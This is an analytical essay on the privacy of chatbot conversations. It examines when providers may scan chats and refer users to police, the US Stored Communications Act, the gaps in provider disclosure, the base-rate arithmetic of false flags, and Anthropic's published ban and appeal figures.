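- **Confidential counselling.** A therapist keeps confidences but may generally disclose a serious, often imminent threat to someone who can prevent it. People tell chatbots dangerous thoughts too, but no professional duty binds the provider, and software usually reads the words first.
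- **Online posts.** Companies monitor and remove posts under their own rules, and must report child abuse material they discover even if nobody is in imminent danger. Providers store chats in much the same way, but people write posts for others to read.
- **Private messages.** The police mainly need a warrant to read someone's email, and a provider can volunteer it only under listed exceptions. The difference is that an email is addressed to a person.

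Cheon and colleagues borrow their safeguards from counselling and private messages, because people do not write to a chatbot for an audience. If they had used online posts as the comparison instead, routine monitoring would be the norm and a provider would have much less to justify. The result therefore depends on the comparison chosen, a difficulty Diamantis also found in comparing search engines to libraries. Tran and colleagues' respondents lend some support to Cheon and colleagues' choice, since they placed chats between email and phone calls and well away from social media posts.

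### Is scanning already normal?

A critic could reply that the baseline does not account for how online services work. Companies have long filtered spam, moderated posts and matched images against databases of known abuse material. If safety monitoring is an established norm, a provider that scans chats is following it, and the analysis would end there under Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's procedure.

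Cheon and colleagues allow disclosed detection and review but give little argument for this. Anyone who thinks scanning private conversations is wrong in itself will feel that they conceded the point too easily.

The critic also infers too quickly that people accept what companies do. Tran and colleagues' respondents doubted that their chats would stay private but still rated sharing them as inappropriate, so people can expect a practice without thinking it right. Some kinds of monitoring also do more harm than others when they make mistakes. A spam filter's worst mistake is usually to put a message in the wrong folder, whereas a mistake in a misuse scan can lead to someone losing an account or being visited by the police.

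Even if the critic is right about scanning, a norm that lets a company check messages to protect its service does not also let it send them to the police, because both the recipient and the purpose change. The case for limiting referral therefore depends much less on the baseline than the case against scanning does.

Another objection is that a scan is not a flow of information if nobody reads the result. The provider's computers have to process the novelist's text to answer her, and nobody learns anything when a second program scans it. This objection is strong in the strict terms of contextual integrity, because the company is both sender and recipient at the detection stage.

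The objection is strongest when the scan neither flags a user nor keeps anything about them. But scanning is meant to single people out, and a flag is new information about a person that goes to a reviewer. The company may also store the result. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, a comparison of five chatbot services, found that safety scores may be kept for seven years. Datta's proposal to count use as a further element would address this directly.

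Scanning may also change what people write, even if no person reads it. The digital-rights group EFF argues that without privacy protections, people would hold back from using chatbots to learn and seek help. The available evidence is about government surveillance. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that fewer people viewed privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American spying. Those readers presumably feared the state rather than a website's filter, so the evidence is more relevant to police referral than to scanning alone.

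### Eight criteria for a referral

Cheon and colleagues turned the norms of the older settings into eight criteria, each classed as *required*, *presumptive* or *recommended*. A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. One that fails a presumptive criterion is justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. Recommended criteria protect users further, but a referral can be justified without meeting them.

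| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| 2. Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| 3. Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| 4. Judgment | Does the decision rest on facts in the conversation? Does a person review it first? Has the company published which facts count? | Required |
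| 5. Recipient | Do only risks to others go to the police, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| 6. Minimal information | Does the company disclose what types of information it passes on, and pass on only what is necessary? | Required |
| 7. Later use | Does the state separately control the use of the conversation to punish the user for it? | Recommended, for the state |
| 8. Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedures? Does it tell the user about the referral once the risk has passed? | Publishing required, telling the user recommended |

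The strength of each condition partly reflects how far three sets of American rules agree: HIPAA's exception for serious threats, California's rules for psychotherapists, and the emergency exception for stored messages. All three require serious harm and a judgment made in good faith or based on facts, so those conditions are required here. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim.

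Cheon and colleagues make two reasonable choices of their own that depart from what the three sets of rules agree on. All three require imminence in some form, but Cheon and colleagues make it only presumptive. Their exception is meant for someone who writes that he has bought a gun for an attack but has not chosen a date. It would allow a referral if the conversation shows concrete means and preparations, and a person confirms both the intent and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. Because software makes mistakes and an arrest is hard to undo, they also require human review and published factors, which none of the three sets of rules requires.

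The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* similarly proposes human-reviewed referrals for threats that are credible, specific and imminent. It would let providers decide how to handle content that is concerning but not clearly illegal.

Under the eight criteria, a provider should not refer fiction or emotional venting if a person who reads the context finds no target, means or preparation. The provider might still refer the novelist, because her chapter names a station, a day and a train. If it were a real plan, the threat would be severe, imminent and aimed at an identifiable target. Almost nothing but the fourth criterion protects her, and it does so only if the reviewer recognises that the text is a novel. None of the eight criteria covers how often reviewers get this wrong.

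The seventh criterion covers what happens after the police have the conversation. In 2026, Florida police arrested a woman on a written-threats charge after Anthropic reported her messages to Claude. Some threat laws are written for threats that reach another person or that another person could see. Whether words typed only to a chatbot qualify is a separate legal question.

Cheon and colleagues suggest that a court should review a police referral before the state punishes a user for the conversation itself. The court could ask whether the referral was justified and whether the user did anything beyond writing. They model this on an American rule that restricts the use of addiction-treatment records against patients. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes, as usual.

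### The emergency exception in US law

The emergency exception comes from the Stored Communications Act, the part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act that covers messages a provider holds. The Act generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of users' communications. According to the text on FindLaw, a provider may disclose them to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency puts "any person" at risk of death or serious injury and requires immediate disclosure. The provider may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency. A similar exception covers account records.

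The exception depends on what the provider honestly believes, so a mistaken referral can still be lawful. "Any person" includes the user, so a provider may report a user's suicide risk to the police, although Cheon and colleagues would prefer to send such cases to crisis support. The exception also applies however the provider came across the message, whether an employee stumbled on one alarming email or software searched every chat.

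Another exception lets a provider give the police material that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appears to concern a crime. A provider that scans for crimes would struggle to argue that it obtained what it found inadvertently.

The Act also creates a small public record of emergency disclosures. Each year, the Attorney General must tell Congress how many accounts were the subject of emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, and summarise the basis for disclosure where an investigation closed without criminal charges. The summaries could reveal something about referrals that did not lead to charges, but the report leaves out all referrals to local police.

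These rules are older than chatbots. The US Code already had the same emergency wording in 2010 (GPO, 2010). In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), Christakis writes that the framework was built for email and messaging and now applies to unusually intimate material, which is hard to interpret and which classifiers judge first.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) considers it likely but notes that no reported decision directly addresses the question. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does. For over 20 years, courts have treated data sent between a person's browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as protected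 contents, and prompts are much like them. A federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to search OpenAI's records, which suggests that the government agrees, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may just have copied a template.

The main argument against coverage is that providers use the chats for their own purposes. One of the Act's prohibitions protects stored contents only if the provider may not access them for purposes beyond storage and processing. California's Court of Appeal held that Meta and Snap fall outside the Act because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business. Chatbot providers look similar, since Christakis found that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default. EFF and two other organisations have asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision.

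Users would lose protection if the Act did not apply. The emergency exception limits what a provider may disclose only because the Act otherwise forbids disclosure. Without that ban, users would depend much more on the provider's own promises. Cheon and colleagues avoid this problem by using the exception as a standard for comparison, without claiming that it binds chatbot companies.

### What the providers disclose

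The baseline allows scanning and review only if providers disclose their scope and standards, so whether current practice meets it depends on what they publish. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, collected in October 2026. Three team members judged each company on the first six criteria, on advance notice and on telling users about referrals afterwards, making 48 judgments in total. They left out the seventh criterion because it concerns the state.

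At first, all three evaluators agreed on 40 of the 48 judgments (83%). They then changed the rule for deciding which of a company's documents takes precedence and repeated the seven judgments it affected. This raised agreement to 41 (85%), and they settled the rest by majority. The evaluators applied their guidelines fairly consistently, but their agreement doesn't show that the guidelines are right. Some of the judgments were also easy, including six on which they agreed because no company mentioned telling users after a referral.

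OpenAI's April 2026 safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks of harm to others. Its privacy policy, updated in September, still lets it share personal data with governments to protect its rights or property, among other purposes. The evaluators first took the broader privacy policy to define what OpenAI had reserved the right to do. They later gave precedence to the more specific safety notice, and this change of rule matters more than the agreement figures.

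Under the later rule, only OpenAI limits referrals to imminent threats to life or physical safety, and only Microsoft limits how much information it hands over. If the general policies prevail instead, no company has either limit. The companies do not state which reading is correct. Cheon and colleagues suggest resolving this by adding a line to the general policy stating that referrals follow the safety notice.

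OpenAI does better than the other companies on some points, whichever document prevails. It is the only one of them to disclose that people decide on referrals and to explain how a case gets from detection to the police. It also stated in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement.

The other companies reserve more discretion to disclose. Anthropic's Usage Policy mentions reporting to the authorities only for child safety, but its consumer terms reserve the right to report users at its "sole discretion". Its privacy policy also allows disclosure to prevent serious harm "to any person or to property", although harm to property alone would not meet the emergency exception. Meta's grounds for disclosure include emergencies, fraud prevention and the protection of its own property. A company-wide Microsoft document allows the company to report crimes against itself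 or its customers, but it may not apply to its chatbot, Copilot. Google and xAI do not specify who might receive the information.

All six companies fall short on three points under either reading. In their published documents, none requires an identifiable target, discloses which facts lead to a referral, or promises to tell the user afterwards. A company may be more careful in practice than its policies require, but users can see only the documents.

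Christakis found similar gaps at the review stage. He compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. Every provider reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini's interface included a warning about this. Users typically could not find out which staff or outside vendors might see their chats. He recommends that providers tell users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to a reviewer.

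Christakis concluded in June 2026 that almost nothing was public about the criteria, volumes and error rates of police referrals. OpenAI has since reported making over 200 referrals in a quarter, which discloses the volume at one company. Under Cheon and colleagues' standard, scanning and review are acceptable in principle, but no provider has fully met the disclosure condition. Referral is further from acceptable because no company has published the facts needed to judge it.

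Providers are more open about government requests for user data than about their own referrals to the police. All the companies except xAI have a general policy of notifying users about such requests, but none extends it to referrals. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires an officer who asks for data in an emergency to explain why there is no time for legal process and how the data would avert the harm. OpenAI has not published similar requirements for its own staff to meet before they contact the police.

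## How many innocent users does a small error rate catch?

Providers publish almost nothing about how often they flag innocent users, so outsiders cannot count these errors, but they can calculate how many a scanner would make under stated assumptions. If the misuse is rare enough, nearly everyone a scanner flags can be innocent, even when it correctly clears 99.9% of innocent users.

### From an error rate to a share of wrong flags

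Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* uses a blood test to explain the problem. A disease affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case, but 1% of healthy people also test positive. If 1,000 people take it, the one ill person tests positive, and so do about ten of the 999 healthy people. So although the test gives 99% of healthy people the correct result, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill.

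The same reasoning gives a formula for misuse. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, and pick a user at random. The chance that she is misusing the service and the system flags her is *s* × *b*. The chance that she is innocent and the system flags her anyway is *f* × (1 − *b*). Every flag is one or the other, so the share of flags that are correct is:

```
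PPV = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))
```

PPV stands for positive predictive value, and the formula is a form of Bayes' rule, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Ignoring *b* is known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

### A hypothetical scanner for planned violence

Suppose a provider has 1 billion users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is planning serious violence. Its scanner flags 90% of those people and 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true base rate.

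| | Planning violence | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 999,990 | 1,008,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 998,990,010 | 998,991,010 |
| All users | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The scanner produces 9,000 correct flags and about 1 million wrong ones, so its PPV is 0.9%. It flags about 111 people who are not planning violence for each person it flags who is. The scanner classifies 99.9% of users correctly, but that figure means little here because a scanner that never flagged anyone would classify 99.999% of them correctly.

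The flag is still strong evidence, because it raises the chance that a user is dangerous roughly 900-fold, from 0.001% to about 0.9%. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, warns against treating a large ratio like this as near-proof of guilt, a mistake known as the *prosecutor's fallacy*. The resulting chance can still be small, and 0.9% may justify looking again but not closing an account, depending on how much harm each mistake would do.

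Even if the system caught every dangerous user, the PPV would rise only to 1%. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0009%, or one wrongly flagged user in every 111,000 innocent ones.

### What human review can fix

If reviewers then uphold 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the wrong ones, they confirm 8,100 dangerous users and about 10,000 innocent ones, which raises the PPV from 0.9% to 45%. But they also dismiss 900 people who really are planning violence, and they have to read about a million innocent people's conversations. At ten minutes a case, the reviews would take about 84 people working full-time for a year.

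The 1% error rate for reviewers is also optimistic, because it has to hold for innocent users the scanner has already flagged, who are the ones most likely to look guilty. A reviewer who would misjudge one in 100 innocent users picked at random will probably misjudge more of these. Reviewers also read the same text that misled the scanner, and they know it was flagged. If they repeat the scanner's mistakes and uphold 10% of its wrong flags, about 100,000 innocent users remain flagged and the PPV falls to 7.5%, even though the scanner is unchanged.

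Sometimes nobody gives a second opinion. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, wrongly accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse material. The material was two legal YouTube videos, which the police had apparently not checked. The BKA admitted the error only after Meister asked about it.

OpenAI makes about 200 police referrals a quarter, far fewer than the 18,100 users whom even the better reviewers in the example would confirm. OpenAI may apply a much stricter test before it calls the police, its scan may miss more, or real plans may be rarer than 1 in 100,000. The example therefore can't be used to estimate how many of OpenAI's referrals are wrong.

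### When the misuse is common

Suppose the provider uses an equally accurate scanner on 1 million new accounts, 5% of which are automated fraud. It flags 45,000 of the 50,000 fraudulent accounts and 950 of the 950,000 genuine ones, so its PPV is 98%.

Only the base rate has changed. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% throughout, the results are:

| Base rate | PPV | Wrong flags for each correct one |
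|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 1 in 20 | 98% | 0.02 |

Among flagged users, the innocent begin to outnumber the guilty when the misuse is about as rare as the scanner's errors. The base-rate objection is therefore strong against scanning everyone for planned massacres and weak against scanning new accounts for fraud. Critics overreach when they apply it to all misuse flagging, and so do providers that cite their success against fraud to defend scanning for violence.

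However, an innocent user has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong flag in both examples, so a high PPV does not make them any safer. The 950 genuine customers may be worse off in one respect, because staff who know that 98% of flags are correct have more reason to disbelieve a flagged customer who protests.

Providers can raise the base rate by screening only people they already have some reason to suspect. As Scientific American notes, doctors usually order a test for someone who already has symptoms, and the disease is far more common among those patients than among the public. A provider could similarly reserve its most intrusive checks for accounts that another user has reported. This works only if the report is separate evidence. If the reporter saw the same chapter that the scanner flagged, the report gives the provider little new evidence.

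### How risk builds up over a year

So far, each user has gone through the scanner once. In practice a provider checks every conversation. If *q* is the chance that it wrongly flags one innocent conversation, the chance that it leaves that conversation alone is 1 − *q*. The chance that it leaves all of *n* conversations alone is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times, provided the errors are independent. So the chance of at least one wrong flag is:

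```
1 − (1 − q)^n
```

Suppose *q* is 1 in 100,000 and an innocent user has 1,000 conversations a year. She then has about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged in a year, and about a 5% chance over five years. Among a billion such users, the provider would wrongly flag about 10 million in the first year.

If the provider ran ten classifiers at once and each made independent mistakes at that rate, the yearly risk would be about 10%. Real classifiers probably make many of the same mistakes, which would lower this figure.

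The errors on one person's conversations are not independent either. Someone who only asks for recipes may have almost no risk. If 200 of the novelist's conversations concern the bombing in her novel and each carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, her chance of at least one wrong flag is about 18%. When errors cluster on people like her, the provider wrongly flags fewer people. But if the average error rate is the same, so is the total number of wrong flags, and its reviewers have just as many to read.

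Repeated scanning also helps catch real attackers, who have more chances to give themselves away. A scanner that flagged only 30% of revealing conversations would catch 83% of attackers who had five of them, again assuming independence. Counting errors per user but successes per conversation, or the reverse, is therefore misleading.

### Screening for many signals at once

Providers also look for patterns across a user's history. Pollanen argues that even when a system requires many suspicious signs, there is often still a real chance of a mistake. He imagines a system that checks everyone for 1,000 signals, such as having visited a particular location, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each signal, so she matches five on average.

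The system flags anyone who matches any 15 of its 1,000 signals, so an innocent person has a 0.0226% chance of being flagged. In a city of a million innocent people, that is about 226 wrong flags. If the system required 15 specific signals chosen in advance, the chance would be only about 3 in 10³⁵, but there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 signals from 1,000.

Pollanen gets this number from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events happen together by chance. If *k* is the number of signals, *p* the chance of matching each one, and *λ* = *kp* the expected number of chance matches, the probability of reaching a threshold of *m* is approximately:

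```
q ≈ 1 − (sum over j = 0, 1, …, m − 1 of e^(−λ) λ^j / j!)
```

Here *λ* is 5 and *m* is 15. The formula adds up the chances of 0 to 14 matches and subtracts the total from 1.

Pollanen contrasts this with DNA evidence. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether searching a large database weakens a DNA match, since a bigger search turns up more coincidences. He thinks each side is right about a different kind of search. A full DNA profile matches a random innocent person about once in a trillion times, so a search of a million profiles would almost never produce a coincidence. A match on 15 loose signals means much less, because 226 coincidences are expected among a million people.

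People who are watched more closely are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 innocent people, under a system that checks for 100 signals and flags anyone who matches at least three. Each resident has a 0.5% chance of matching any given signal in the lightly watched neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the heavily watched one. The system wrongly flags about 1,400 people in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 32,300 in the heavily watched one, so a fourfold increase in exposure produces about 23 times as many wrong flags. A terrorism scholar is in a similar position to residents of the heavily watched neighbourhood, because her ordinary work produces extra matches.

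Signals also tend to occur together. Someone writing about a station bombing will probably ask about explosives, crowds and the police response, and a system that treats these questions as independent will overestimate how unusual that person is. Pollanen calculates that such correlations greatly reduce the number of people a system can screen reliably, though he describes this part of his analysis as heuristic.

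His argument that a system with a fixed threshold fails abruptly as its operator collects more data is less convincing. In his border-security example, the system starts with 100 signals, each with a 1% chance of a match, and flags anyone who matches five. If the number of signals grows by 50% a year, innocent travellers match five on average after about four years, and by his formula the system would then flag over half of them. But the same formula gives a rate of about 0.4% on the first day, or nearly 4,000 people in a million, so the system was already making many mistakes before it collected more data.

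Pollanen also claims that beyond a critical scale, neither a different threshold nor a better algorithm can prevent failure. He counts a system as unreliable once it is likely to flag even one innocent person, and hardly any scanner used on a billion people could meet that standard. In his example of 1,000 signals, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 would cut the expected wrong flags from 226 per million people to about 0.3. A higher threshold would also make the system miss more real targets, but his main results cannot measure this because they assume that everyone is innocent.

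He did not test his predictions on a working surveillance system. It is also unclear how closely chatbot monitoring resembles his model, which counts every match equally. A classifier built from a language model can use the novelist's outline as context and classify her questions as harmless. His model fits better if a provider adds up many weak signals about an account, but providers do not publish how they combine signals.

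### What providers have measured

The most useful public figure on live traffic comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a system for stopping jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Researchers ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a *shadow deployment*, meaning that it processed the traffic without deciding what users received. A quick first check sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier. The system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of queries, so the second classifier cleared more than 99% of what reached it.

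That 0.05% is the share of queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower. Even so, if refusals fell at random at this rate of 1 in 2,000, 39% of users who sent 1,000 queries a year would be refused at least once that year. Most of them would lose only an answer. We can't tell from this figure how many innocent people a provider suspects of misuse, because a refusal need not lead to a flag on the account.

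An earlier version of the system refused fewer queries, 0.038%, but it needed 150% extra computing power instead of 3.5%, and testers found serious weaknesses in it more often. The designers accepted about a third more refusals to reduce both problems. That may well have been the right choice, but it affected how many innocent users would be inconvenienced, and those users had no part in it.

Error rates on test sets vary much more. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, tested three Claude models on biological sequences, some toxic and some harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified no harmless sequences as hazardous, but it also let every toxin through. It rejected only one sequence, a harmless one, and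 its output gave invalid codes as the reason.

These rates are per sequence, and they too measure refusals. *BioFirewall* treats a refusal as a response to policy, not as a finding that the sequence is dangerous, so the 37.6% of harmless requests that Sonnet 5 refused are not false accusations. The rate also can't be applied to ordinary users, few of whom ever submit a biological sequence.

A detector's reported error rate can depend as much on how researchers count as on the detector itself. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a detector for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. The detector can allow an item, block it or refer it to a person. On the same test run, its false-positive rate was 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on how the researchers reduced these three outcomes to two.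 Its sensitivity was 94.77% under one method and 0.80% under the other. The detector sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer, which neither pair of figures shows.

The false-positive rate of a misuse scanner is ambiguous in the same way. A provider could report a low rate by counting only bans, even if its staff read the private conversations of many more innocent people before clearing them. Providers that publish a rate need to specify which step it describes.

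European transparency reports are an obvious place to publish error rates. Anthropic's overview for May to December 2025 describes its classifiers and account-level actions but gives no error rates. Anthropic reports the numbers in separate templates, whose format the overview calls "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". The templates cover only the parts of the service that fall under the EU's Digital Services Act.

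None of these measurements gives the share of innocent accounts that a provider flags, suspends or reports in a year, which is what the novelist would most want to know. Counts of bans and successful appeals give only indirect evidence of it.

### Does the base-rate argument hold up in practice?

In 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the same argument to intrusion detection, the use of software to spot attacks on computer systems. In his example, only 20 of a million daily log records belonged to an attack. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than missed attacks do.

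A 2003 US National Academies report on lie detectors made the same point about screening employees. Its example was polygraph tests for 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. A stricter threshold would fail only about 40 loyal employees but miss eight of the ten spies.

The security expert Bruce Schneier applied the argument to programs that search phone records and other data for terrorists. Scientific American reports his rough estimate that such programs would raise tens of millions of false alarms for each real threat they uncovered. The magazine concludes that the programs will fail, but the arithmetic alone can't prove that, because a program's PPV depends on how good its signals are and whom it screens.

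Scientific American's other example shows how much a system's accuracy matters. In 2017, Welsh police used facial recognition on about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, 2,297 of them wrongly, for a PPV of 7%. Scientific American says the software "wasn't broken" and blames the indiscriminate screening. But the software wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the people it scanned, more than ten times the rate of the hypothetical scanner for violence. With an error rate of 0.1% and the same number of correct matches, about half the flags would have been right.

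Scanning for child abuse images is a closer comparison with chatbots, because companies scan private material on a huge scale and the police sort what they receive. In a joint press release, Germany's interior ministry, federal police and child abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025) said the federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375 (48%) were not. The share was similar in 2023, when 89,336 of 180,287 reports were relevant (Bundestag, 2025).

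The share has apparently changed little since. Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA was still receiving over 500 reports a day in June 2026, and that about half were not criminally relevant. The EU rule that expressly allowed voluntary scanning had expired in April, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap continued to scan on other legal grounds.

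These figures are evidence against the most extreme form of the base-rate argument, that nearly all the reports would be wrong. Hash-matching probably explains part of the difference, because it detects copies of known images and rarely depends on judging what someone intends. Abuse images are also likely to be more common than plans for a massacre. A scan for violent intent has neither advantage, so providers can't assume that half of their violence flags would be correct.

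The 48% is best read as a rough guide to the PPV of the whole chain of scanning, reporting and forwarding, judged by German criminal law. It is not a false-positive rate, because it describes reports rather than innocent users, and one person may be the subject of several reports. It also includes cases that are not machine errors. An image can be illegal in the United States and legal in Germany, and a software match can be accurate even if the police find no crime.

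According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president, Holger Münch, said that the police forwarded cases from these reports to state authorities 16,000 times in 2024. That is about 8% of the reports, but the other 92% were not necessarily mistaken. The police may combine several reports into one case, and they cannot always identify a suspect. Münch said that 75% of leads currently allow them to identify one.

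Austria's records are less helpful. When a member of parliament asked how many NCMEC reports the police screened out after examining them, the interior minister replied that they check every report, and gave no figure (Karner, 2026). He said that reports connected with Austria rose from 15,882 in 2023 to 21,830 in 2025. The specialist police unit had five posts, the same number as in 2018, or over 4,000 reports a year for each post.

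## What do published figures and known cases show about wrongful suspensions?

Twice a year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many of the banned users appealed, and how many bans it lifted on appeal. In the latest figures, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The *overturn rate* in the table is the share of appeals that end with the ban lifted.

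| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans lifted on appeal | Overturn rate | Lifted bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

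The overturn rate was low until the end of 2025 and then roughly tripled. Anthropic does not explain the increase alongside the figures. Its systems may have made more mistakes as they banned more people, which would be bad for users, or its staff may have become more willing to reverse mistakes they used to let stand, which would be good for them. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

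### Why neither ratio is an error rate

The novelist can't tell from the table what share of bans fall on people who did nothing wrong, mainly because so few people appeal. In early 2026, there were 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and about 11 million bans went uncontested.

People who appeal also differ from people who don't. Someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts will usually replace a banned one without appealing, whereas a novelist who has lost her drafts has a strong reason to appeal. If that pattern is typical, the overturn rate overstates the share of all bans that are wrong. But it could also understate that share, because a wrongly banned user with a free account may just switch to another chatbot, while a fraudster loses nothing by appealing.

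The outcome of an appeal does not prove whether the user broke the rules. A provider may lift a ban because it decides to give a real offender a second chance. It may also lift one because a thief broke the rules from a stolen account, in which case the account was misused but its owner was innocent. A mistaken ban may be upheld because the person deciding the appeal misreads the user's content in the same way as the first reviewer.

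The totals also mix very different kinds of case. Anthropic named only breaches of its Usage Policy as grounds for enforcement in late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). From late 2025, it also named breaches of its consumer terms, commercial terms and supported regions policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company may have widened the count then, or it may only have described it more fully. Either way, the same total now includes people planning attacks and customers in unsupported countries. Because it counts accounts, a fraudster with a thousand accounts is also counted a thousand times.

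The errors may be concentrated in a small part of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that 11 million of the bans in early 2026 correctly removed fake accounts created in bulk, and the other 400,000 fell on ordinary people. If all 42,000 bans that were lifted had been mistakes affecting those ordinary people, Anthropic would have been wrong in 0.4% of all its bans but in 10.5% of its bans on ordinary people.

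Timing may distort the rate as well. Some appeals filed in June 2026 were probably still undecided when the period ended, and Anthropic does not state whether all the lifted bans resulted from appeals filed in the same half-year.

Overturn rates are also hard to compare between companies. Maynard analysed large platforms' reports under the EU's Digital Services Act for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints whose outcome they disclosed. That is almost four times Anthropic's latest rate, but a few services, such as TikTok and Instagram, received most of those complaints, and Maynard warns that services define a complaint differently.

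The Appeals Centre, an independent body that settles disputes between European users and social media platforms, often can't check whether a platform was right to uphold a suspension. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needs in the vast majority of suspension cases. Chatbot companies might be more willing to share evidence, but they have more reason to withhold it because it consists of private conversations.

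### How many of the 2026 bans were wrong?

Three published numbers give two estimates of how many users Anthropic wrongly banned in early 2026, and one is nearly 29 times the other. Both assume that Anthropic lifted every wrong ban that was appealed and no correct ones. If every wrongly banned user appealed, 42,000 bans were wrong. The total rises to about 1.2 million if bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that were appealed, at 10.6%.

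Both figures depend on assumptions that are almost certainly false, so neither is an estimate. The true number could be below 42,000 if Anthropic lifted many bans out of leniency, or above 1.2 million if it often upheld wrongful ones.

The result depends heavily on who appeals. Assuming Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, about 133,000 of the bans were wrong if wrongly banned users were ten times as likely to appeal as rightly banned ones, and about 2.2 million were wrong if they were half as likely. Anthropic could narrow this range by rechecking a random sample of its bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

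Even someone who knew the true number of wrong bans could not calculate the false-positive rate, because Anthropic does not publish the total number of innocent accounts alongside its ban figures.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published far more detail about a small number of its bans. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. A headline could easily shorten this to "67% of banned accounts", which would wrongly suggest that two-thirds of all the accounts Anthropic bans belong to hackers.

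Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so the 832 accounts would be fewer than one in 1,700 of those bans even if they all came from that period.

The bigger problem is how Anthropic chose the 832 accounts. If it had drawn them at random from all its bans, the 67.3% would probably be accurate to within about three percentage points. But *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers only accounts banned under the cyber rules, and only those with enough information to match to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The typical account had used 16 of these techniques. A customer banned for living in an unsupported country could not have been included. A security student banned by mistake would also have been less likely to qualify, because she would have left fewer techniques to match.

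The study also does not test whether the bans were correct. It treats every account as malicious and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. Anthropic's safety classifiers supply part of that score, and Claude grades the user's technical skill. If a classifier misclassified an account, the same error could raise the account's score, so a high score is not independent evidence that the ban was correct.

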